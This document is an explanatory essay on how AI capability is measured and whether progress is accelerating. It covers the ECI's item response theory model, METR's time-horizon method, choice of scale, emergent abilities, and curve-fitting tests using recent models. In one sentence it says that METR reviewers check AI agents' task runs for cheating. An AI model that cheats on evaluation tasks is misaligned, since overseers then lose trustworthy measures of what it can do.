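Pretraining loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, so researchers track finished models with scales built from test results. The two best known are the ECI and METR's time horizon. Each uses a formula to convert a table of successes and failures into one number per model. A jump in the trend may therefore come from the models, the tasks or the formula.

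### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a few years of progress. Early models score close to zero on it, and later ones score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI connects old and new benchmarks through item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams whose questions differ in difficulty. A model's chance of success, or its expected score on a benchmark, depends on its ability minus the difficulty:

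expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how steeply the score rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch AI expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly, while those with shallower curves can separate models over a wider range.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness of 0.1, and model A scores 73 per cent on the easier one and 27 per cent on the harder one. By the formula, A's ability is 10 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the harder one's, so the benchmarks are 20 points apart. If model B scores 73 per cent on the harder benchmark, its ability is 20 points above A's, even if nobody ran B on the easier one.

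In practice Epoch AI knows neither the abilities nor the difficulties beforehand, so it looks for the combination that best fits the whole table of results. A model's score can therefore change when Epoch AI adds results for other models. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These anchors are arbitrary, so neither a score of 150 nor a slope of 10 points a year means anything on its own. But a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress, if the scale is sound.

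Equal gains on the index do not produce equal gains on a benchmark. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a deliberately simple model of the private problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In that model, a score of 50 per cent corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 and a score of 95 per cent to an ECI of 176, which implies a curve with a steepness of about 0.2. Models with ECI scores of 150, 160, 170 and 180 would then solve about 9, 42, 85 and 98 per cent of the problems. ECI rises by 10 points each time, but the benchmark score rises by 33 points, then 43, then 13.

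The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. An index with more software engineering benchmarks could therefore have ranked Fable 5.1 first. Developers can also train towards well-known benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are.

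### The revision of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets analysts compare models directly. A Bayesian model starts from a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and steepness, then gives more weight to the combinations that fit the observed scores. This produces a large set of plausible scales instead of a single best one. To compare two models, an analyst can count how often each ranks higher across the set.

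Estimating the uncertainty in the gap between two models' scores directly is more informative than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. If a benchmark turns out to be harder than Epoch AI thought, the scores of all models tested on it rise together, so the gap between two models can be much more certain than either score.

The new index still depends on technical choices, including how perfect scores are treated (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). The formula never reaches 100 per cent at any finite ability, so an analyst has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. On the FrontierMath curve above, 99 per cent corresponds to an ECI of 184 and 99.9 per cent to 195, although a test of 100 questions is too short to distinguish them. The effect on a real ECI score should be smaller, because the model's other results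 limit it. It will still matter most for the newest models, which are the most likely to get perfect scores and whose scores show whether a trend has recently changed.

A week after the revision, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Any measure of its lead over an earlier model should use scores from the same edition of the index.

### How METR measures a time horizon

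METR anchors its scale to human working time so that a score has meaning outside the test. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there were typically about four human attempts per task, and that METR used an expert's estimate for 29 per cent of tasks because it had no valid measurements.

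According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI then gets six independent runs at each task, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and *a* and *b* are the numbers to estimate. The chance is 50 per cent when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes. With *a* = 3.6 and *b* = 0.6, for example, that horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same model would have a 77 per cent chance on a 16-minute task and a 23 per cent chance on a 256-minute task. Its 80 per cent horizon would be about 13 minutes, about a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found about the same ratio between the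 two horizons in its data.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison have little background on each task, so METR likens them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the codebase would usually be quicker.

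### Three doubling times and three sets of tasks

The AI 2027 forecasters used a seven-month doubling time from the first version of METR's scale, released in March 2025. METR suspected some acceleration in 2024, but when it left out the shortest tasks, growth in 2023–2025 was within 11 per cent of the long-run rate. By early 2026 the tasks had become too easy. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. With these changes, METR estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023, about a fifth shorter than the version 1.0 estimate for the same period.

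Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the third version on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended than those in the original suite, with some requiring judgement.

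These estimates correspond to annual growth of 3.3-fold, 6.9-fold and 10-fold. The period and the tasks changed along with the models, so the increase does not by itself show that progress is accelerating. When METR changed the tasks between versions 1.0 and 1.1, the estimated pace for the same years rose noticeably. METR could find out how much of the latest change is real by calculating the doubling time for the same models on the old and new tasks.

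Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for times based on few attempts or on guesses. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The doubling time depends on the ratios between horizons, so an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor cancels out.

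An error that grows with task length would distort the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to the others, and the time horizon has grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### How a scale creates or hides a jump

Tasks with many steps, like the 20-step one in the previous section, show how this happens. On a 30-step task, the chance of success rises from about 4 to 55 per cent when accuracy per step rises from 90 to 98 per cent. The next table follows a model whose error rate per step falls by a factor of five every year. The last column gives the number of steps at which its chance of success is 50 per cent.

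| Year | Accuracy per step | Success on the 30-step task | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 4% | 7 |
| 2 | 98% | 55% | 34 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 89% | 173 |
| 4 | 99.92% | 98% | 866 |

All three columns describe the same model, but their trends look different. The score on the 30-step task barely changes for a year, then jumps 51 points, then rises more slowly. Accuracy per step improves a lot in the first year and hardly at all after the second. Once accuracy is high, the horizon grows about fivefold a year, which looks steady on a logarithmic scale.

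The example assumes that every step is equally risky, which may not be true of real tasks. Toby Ord observed in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute of human time fitted METR's data well, but he and others later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't show whether the risk declines within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 20 per cent risk at each step and the other half 1 per cent. The average risk is 10.5 per cent at the first step. By the eleventh it is 3 per cent, because the model has already failed most of the hard tasks, even though the risk within each task never changed.

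If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, a model is exactly as likely to succeed in two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task. Zhao finds that five frontier models in METR's first data set succeeded in both runs more often than this. Under several assumptions that the data can't verify, this would mean that risk rises as a task goes on. It could also mean that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty, and in version 1.1 the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Forecasters should therefore be wary of calculating success on a month-long task from success on short ones.

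### The dispute over emergent abilities

The arithmetic of the 30-step task was central to a dispute in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, listed abilities found in larger models but not smaller ones, such as adding three-digit numbers. Performance on these tasks stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

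Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the sharpness came from all-or-nothing scoring, which multiplies together the accuracies on several digits, as in the table above. When they instead measured how far GPT-3's answers were from the correct ones, the sudden rise became gradual. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

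Scoring does not explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some benchmarks models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

These findings are compatible. In the 30-step example, smooth measurements can reveal in advance when a model will start to succeed, because anyone who knows the error rate and the number of steps can calculate the result. For a real task, such as breaking into a well-defended network, nobody knows how many steps there are or which errors the model could recover from, so the date of the first success can still come as a surprise.

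### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on version 1.1, with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and judged the curve by how well it predicted success on held-out groups of tasks.

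The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Tasks in the flat range vary in difficulty, but their length does little to predict which ones are hard. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's two statistical models predicted better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. The advantage comes mainly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The kink matters for the dispute over acceleration because a trend that starts in 2023 begins inside the flat region, where horizons can grow quickly without much gain in ability. GPT-4, released that year, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. This may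 exaggerate the pace of progress in the first years after 2023, but it can't explain fast growth among models that were already past 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their own estimates of each model's ability without converting them into minutes, and the points almost coincided with METR's chart (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's published horizons may therefore measure general ability on these tasks better than they measure human time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their result gives some support for reading the chart as a steady rise in ability.

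### Saturation and wide intervals

A scale becomes less precise as models approach the maximum score on the tests behind it. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple model in which a FrontierMath score of 50 per cent gives the ECI to within 0.75 points either way, but a score of 95 per cent gives it only to within 4. This is because the slope of the curve is *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is about a fifth as steep at 95 per cent as at 50 per cent. The same error in the score therefore produces an error about five times as large in estimated ability.

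In early 2026, the time horizon test suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. If that figure is exact, the improvement could be anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of 13. Only 19 tasks took people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, which is good evidence that it could do long tasks but leaves its exact horizon very uncertain. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

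Higher success thresholds don't solve the problem. A 99 per cent horizon would be shorter, and so further from the top of the scale, but METR says measuring it accurately would take many more tasks. It also says the result would be very sensitive to broken tasks. If 2 per cent of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, no model could reach 99 per cent at any length.

Longer tasks would extend the scale, but it is unclear what counts as a very long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Cotra points out that most software projects lasting months can also be split into smaller pieces, while a one-hour debugging job can hardly be split at all. If splitting worked perfectly, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, and its horizon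 would have no clear upper limit. She thinks splitting probably won't work that well, because people benefit from knowing the whole project they are working on. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would exclude the time that adding people can save.

### Does capability have a natural unit?

Even with unlimited tasks, it would be hard to establish that progress has accelerated, because that requires knowing whether one improvement was larger than another. Benchmarks are fairly good at showing which of two models is better, but not by how much. A degree of temperature means the same thing at 10 degrees as at 80 because the scale is based on a theory of heat, and there is no such theory of general capability.

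Epoch AI says a 10-point gain on the ECI should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped formula, with only difficulty and steepness varying. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. IQ tests have the same weakness. The step from 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145 by convention, and no measurement shows that the two are equal increases in intelligence.

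The choice between hours and doublings also affects how large a gain looks. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the estimated time horizon rose by seven hours, more than in all previous AI history. That was 1.3 doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on an ECI chart and an exponential curve on a chart of hours could describe the same progress.

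Agreement between the two scales is also weaker evidence than it seems. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in how they choose tasks could bend both trends at once.

### Findings that survive a change of scale

The objection does not affect conclusions about order and dates, which are the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. If one company reaches a score nine months after another, it is nine months behind whether the chart shows points, doublings or hours. Two companies' speeds can also be compared over the same stretch of the scale. If one takes six months to go from 150 to 160 and the other takes twelve, the first is twice as fast over that stretch, however much capability the stretch represents.

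Comparing current and past rates of progress is harder, because the two periods cover different parts of the scale. An analyst can check such a comparison by repeating it on other plausible scales. In the next table, an index rises from 100 to 120 over two years and then follows one of three paths. The last column repeats the calculation on the logarithm of the score, which shrinks gaps between high scores more than gaps between low ones.

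| Gain in years 1–2 | Gain in years 3–4 | Slope ratio, original scale | Slope ratio, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20 points | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 20 points | 24 points | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 20 points | 40 points | 2.00 | 1.58 |

An acceleration of 20 per cent disappears on the second scale, so it may only reflect the choice of units. A doubling is smaller on the second scale but is still an acceleration. A safety policy with a threshold of exactly 2 would therefore have to specify the scale as well as the number.

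A change of scale tends to distort abrupt changes in a trend less than gradual ones. A smooth change of scale stretches the scores just before and just after a break by nearly the same factor. If the doubling in the last row happened suddenly at the end of year 2, comparing the months on either side would give a ratio of nearly 2 on both scales. But the right change of scale can straighten a gradual bend over several years.

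The analyst has to decide which scales count as reasonable before seeing the results, since a strange enough scale can remove almost any acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian's method, which tests each curve on tasks that were not used to fit it, would exclude scales that describe the data badly. It also helps to leave out one benchmark at a time because, unlike a change of units, a change in the mix of tests can reverse the order of two models, as it did for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

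METR's exponential trend does fairly well on such checks. Changing the human times barely affects the doubling time, and the trend looks almost the same in units of ability as in doublings of the horizon. But both checks used tasks that take people up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay nearly straight beyond that. If there were another range of longer tasks where difficulty rose little with human time, horizons would grow faster there even if ability kept improving at the same pace.

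## Testing whether capability rises at a constant rate

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, reported that capability rose linearly. In April 2026, Epoch AI found in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* that accelerating curves predicted the index better than a single straight line. The second study is a good example of how to test a claim about a trend. The researchers measured how well each curve forecast the scores of models left out of the fit, then checked whether the result depended on their choice of data or on any one model.

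### Which models to include

Epoch AI used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. It took the logarithm of the time horizon so that a constant doubling time would give a straight line. Using several measures protects against a fault in one of them, but these four overlap. The ECI includes maths benchmarks and WeirdML, so agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

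The researchers prepared each series in four ways:

- Record models: only models that beat every earlier release.
- Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- Daily best: the highest score so far on each day.
- Daily interpolated: the same, but with a straight line between one record and the next.

A list of models that set record scores follows the frontier, but it favours lucky scores. Suppose 20 models are equally capable and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 2.8 points too high on average, so the record rises as models are tested, even without any progress. Using named releases reduces this problem because a model still counts if its score is disappointing.

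The daily versions deal with release frequency. In an ordinary fit, a period with many releases gets more weight than a quiet one. Giving every day equal weight solves this, but carrying the best score forward can make progress seem to speed up when releases become more frequent. Suppose developers' best private model improves by 12 points a year and they release it once a year. The best public model is then six months, or 6 points, behind on average. If they switch to a release every two months, the average gap shrinks to 1 point. The best public score gains an extra 5 points from the switch, even though research has not sped up. Interpolation removes the effect in this example, because every release lies on the same straight line.

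### Eight curves, judged by their forecasts

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each version of the data. In the formulas, *y* is the score and *t* is the number of years since the series began.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Own *a* and *b* for each group | Can jump and change slope |
| Line with at most one break | Software picks the date, if any | Constant on each side of the break |
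| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises, depending on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

A curve with more parameters will usually fit past data better, even if it is only fitting noise. The researchers therefore used expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and forecast the later scores. Then they added the next observation, refitted the curves and forecast again, and repeated this to the end of the series. They measured the typical size of the errors over the six months after each cutoff, which is long enough to test a real forecast and still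 leaves several forecasts to check.

To see whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few models, Epoch AI repeated the ranking after dropping each observation in turn. For the daily series it dropped blocks covering 10 per cent of the data, because neighbouring days usually describe the same model. It also counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5 per cent of the repeats. This rule is generous for short series, because with 20 observations or fewer a curve has to beat the winner only once. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate and does not treat it as a formal statistical test.

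The procedure can't remove hindsight from the choice of curves. Nobody in June 2024 would have proposed separate lines for reasoning models, since OpenAI released the first ones that September. The list of curves also favours acceleration, because only those with separate lines or a break can describe a slowdown.

*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) instead fits an S-shaped curve with a ceiling to METR's time horizons. It places recent progress in the nearly straight middle of the curve, without claiming that a plateau is certain. This is a reasonable alternative, but the paper tests it only on the data used to fit it, because there are so few models. The fit also minimises squared errors in hours, so a one-hour error counts the same for a ten-hour horizon as for a six-minute one, and the last few models largely determine the curve. Later results have not favoured a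 plateau. The day after the paper's date, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was more than double its predecessor's, and METR's estimate of the doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months.

### Acceleration on three measures

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, with similar results for all four ways of preparing the data.

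In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted the two lines again to newer ECI data. Record models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year, and record reasoning models by 14. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace.

The slope ratio depends heavily on GPT-4, the earliest of the ten models on the slower line, whose score has an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of that interval and nothing else changed, the old pace would be 8.8 points a year and the slope ratio would be 1.6. At the top of the interval, the old pace would be 4.7 points a year and the ratio would be 3.0. Progress sped up in both cases, but whether the pace at least doubled depends on GPT-4's true score.

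WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line gave the best forecasts. The benchmark's creator reached a similar conclusion using time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon on these problems rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling roughly every five months. The horizon more than tripled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1-preview in September. It doubled about every five months before that jump and about every six and a half months after it. Reasoning models may therefore have caused a one-time jump on WeirdML without making the trend faster, but the uncertainty intervals are wide.

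Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Few benchmarks cover enough years of models to test for acceleration. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and maths, where developers have concentrated their efforts and a computer can check the answers. The finding may therefore not extend to work such as legal advice, where it is harder to tell whether an answer is right.

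The WeirdML series may also be too short to reveal an acceleration, because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Suppose an index gains 10 points a year and then 15, and scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. The index has one model a quarter, covering one year before the change and a year and a half after it. Even an analyst who knew the date of the change would find it statistically significant only about 40 per cent of the time. If the rate instead doubled to 20 points a year, the change would be significant about 92 per cent of the time. With two years of data on either side, the smaller change would be significant about 93 per cent of the time. If WeirdML scores are about this noisy, the result is fair evidence against a doubling but weak evidence against a smaller acceleration.

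### Why several curves fit equally well

Accelerating curves can be nearly identical over the period with data and differ enormously afterwards. The next table shows points gained on an imaginary index since its start. All four curves agree at the end of years 2 and 4, and the data stop at year 4.

| Curve | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 4.5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 6.0 | 12 | 24.0 | 36 | 42.0 | 60 |
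| Quadratic | 4.5 | 12 | 22.5 | 36 | 43.9 | 72 |
| Exponential | 5.0 | 12 | 21.9 | 36 | 45.1 | 84 |
| Hyperbola | 5.1 | 12 | 21.6 | 36 | 46.3 | 108 |

In the first four years, the curves in the table are never more than 2.4 points apart. That is about the uncertainty in a single ECI score, so an analyst can't tell from the data which curve is right. Six months later the gap is only 4.3 points, but by year 6 it is 48, and the hyperbola reaches infinity in year 8. An analyst can therefore reject a constant rate and still have no reliable forecast for two years ahead. A safety team planning that far ahead should check its plan against several of the curves.

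### Claude Fable 5.2 as a test of the trend

Later models can test Epoch AI's September fit, which used data from before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The fit predicts an ECI score of 167.9 for 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about 6 points above the trend line, or five months ahead of it. If the trend was right, the chance of a score that high was slightly less than 5 per cent.

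The interval is this wide because Epoch AI repeated the fit on 500 resampled versions of the index, which allows for errors in the scores. The 13 records used to fit the line scatter around it by only about 1.2 points. A forecast based on that scatter alone would have given a range of 165.4 to 170.4, and a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 for a score of 174.

A 5 per cent event is also less surprising when it has many chances to happen. The reasoning line gained eight new records in the year to June 2026. At that rate, if the errors are independent, at least one record would land in the top 5 per cent of its predicted range in about one year in three, even if the trend never changed.

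Some of the surprise may also come from the revision of the ECI, because the September trend used the old edition and Fable 5.2's score came from the new one. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the revision moved scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* gives newer scores for four models from late 2025, and they are about 1 point higher on average than in September. The page also gives the best ECI score as 173. If the whole trend moved up by a point, it would predict about 169. A score of 173 or 174 would then be inside the interval, with a chance of roughly 8 to 16 per cent.

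Such revisions can matter even more on other indexes, such as the one from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In September, its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave that model a score of 61. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but implies scores of about 62 and 57. Comparing the new model with the September score would have shown a gain of only about 1 point.

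A recent doubling of the pace would also have produced Fable 5.2's score. If the pace of the reasoning trend had doubled in June 2026, just after the last record in the September fit, the trend would have reached about 168.6 on 3 September and 173.9 on 9 November. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scores 169 in the new edition. An analyst who had given this doubling a 10 per cent chance beforehand would raise it to about 53 per cent after seeing Fable 5.2, because a score of at least 174 is about ten times as likely under the doubling as under the old trend. Adjusting for the revision would lower this to about 25 to 40 per cent. But the date of the doubling was chosen after the scores were known, and a one-off gain would also fit them. Bogaart and colleagues are right to call the result just one data point.

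### Choosing a break after seeing the data

Picking the date of a change in hindsight makes chance patterns look significant. An analyst who runs independent tests on 20 dates, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. Tests of neighbouring dates overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5 per cent.

In an earlier study, Epoch AI found the 90 per cent acceleration in the ECI by searching 5,000 possible dates for a change in slope. The data included only 17 record models, so most of those dates were nearly equivalent. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. A standard score that penalises extra parameters favoured the bent line over the straight one by a factor of 13.5. The penalty counted the break date as one parameter, which may be too little for a date found by search.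 A safer check would be to simulate many series with a constant trend, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds a bend at least as convincing.

The study's 90 per cent interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the first reasoning models appeared. This doesn't necessarily contradict the later finding, because the method required the two lines to meet at the break and so couldn't represent a jump. When extended backwards, the separate lines from September 2026 meet in about February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models. A sudden jump in September 2024 could therefore look like a bend that spring.

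Resampling is another common check, but it doesn't correct for the search. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* removes a random 20 per cent of METR's data, repeats this several thousand times, and finds that a bent line usually fits better than a straight one. This shows that the bend doesn't depend on a few models. But any two samples share most of their data, so their agreement can't show that the bend is more than chance.

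Epoch AI's earlier study also resampled its records, and the bent line scored better in 80 to 90 per cent of the samples, depending on the penalty. These percentages are harder to interpret because the records aren't independent. Each one has to beat the last, and several come from closely related models, such as o1, o3 and o3-pro. If related models share a strength that the benchmarks reward, three high scores may be little more evidence than one.

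### The AI Security Institute's trends

Government evaluators have data on other abilities, but a list of gains doesn't test whether capability rises at a constant rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of tests on more than 30 models. Models completed 9 per cent of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in late 2023 and 50 per cent by the time of the report. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with over ten years of experience.

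A rise from 9 to 50 per cent could come from steady progress, because success rates follow an S-shaped curve, as in the FrontierMath example in the previous section. The odds of success rose about tenfold in those two years. Another tenfold rise in the odds over the two years before would have raised the success rate only from 1 to 9 per cent, so progress would appear to speed up even if capability rose at a constant rate.

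The institute's data could still help with the main weakness of Epoch AI's study, which is that it concentrates on maths and programming. The institute developed its chemistry and biology questions privately, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, and it compares the models with human experts. In 2024, it first tested a model that beat biology PhD holders. With dated scores for each model, researchers could fit the same eight curves to biology and chemistry and see whether progress in those subjects also sped up.

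## Telling a one-off jump from a faster trend, and counting jumps

A score well above the trend, like Claude Fable 5.2's, can come from a one-off gain or from a faster pace. One regression can represent both:

*y* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *S* + *d* × *S* × (*t* − *T*) + *ε*

Here *y* is the score, *t* is time in years, *T* is the date of the suspected break and *ε* is random error. *S* is 0 before the break and 1 after it, so the *c* and *d* terms apply only after the break. The level shift is *c*, in points. The slope change is *d*, in points a year, so the slope ratio is (*b* + *d*) / *b*. Epoch AI's earlier search for a break left out *c* because it required the two lines to meet.

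### Why the first models after a break say so little

A model released *h* years after the break should lie *c* + *d* × *h* points above the old line. With only one such model, the analyst has one equation and two unknowns, the jump *c* and the increase in yearly pace *d*. Suppose an index had been rising 12 points a year, and a model released two months after the break is 6 points above the line. The index could have jumped 6 points with no change in pace, quadrupled its pace with no jump, or jumped 4 points and doubled its pace.

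More models help, mainly because time passes between them. The next table assumes a new model every two months, starting at the break, and a standard error of 2 points on each score. It also assumes, optimistically, that the analyst knows the old pace exactly.

| Models since the break | Time covered | 95% margin of error for the new pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | ±33 points a year |
| 3 | 4 months | ±17 |
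| 4 | 6 months | ±11 |
| 5 | 8 months | ±7 |
| 7 | 12 months | ±4 |

A doubling adds 12 points a year in this example, so it takes about six months to stand out from the noise. Even then, the analyst would miss it about 40 per cent of the time.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the slope ratio

Anthropic had much less than six months of data when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced the AECI, which combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic took the best score for each of its models, dropped any model that did not beat the company's previous record, and fitted two straight lines with a break between them, placing the break in turn at each of the three models before Mythos. The ratio of the two slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

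With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, the slope after the break depends almost entirely on the gain from that model to Mythos, which came two months later. If Anthropic had announced Mythos a month later than it did, with the same score, the gain would have been spread over three months and that slope would have been a third lower.

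All three breaks come before Mythos, so the method counts a jump at Mythos as a change in slope. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, published later in April, gives a trend of about 13.6 points a year for the eight record models up to Opus 4.6, and puts Mythos 5.8 points above it. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were exactly on that trend, a line through those two models and Mythos would rise by about 29 points a year, almost the same as Anthropic's 28.8, even though the calculation assumes no change in pace. A one-off jump would therefore have produced the slope ratio of 1.86.

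At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic admitted Opus 4.7 was the weaker model. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old trend, or less than a month ahead, and Anthropic considered that gap within the error bars. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card, concludes that Mythos was above the trend because it was a larger model.

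This fits a level shift better than a general change of pace, which should have lifted Opus 4.7 as well. But Opus 4.7 came too soon after Mythos to show whether Mythos would speed up work on later models.

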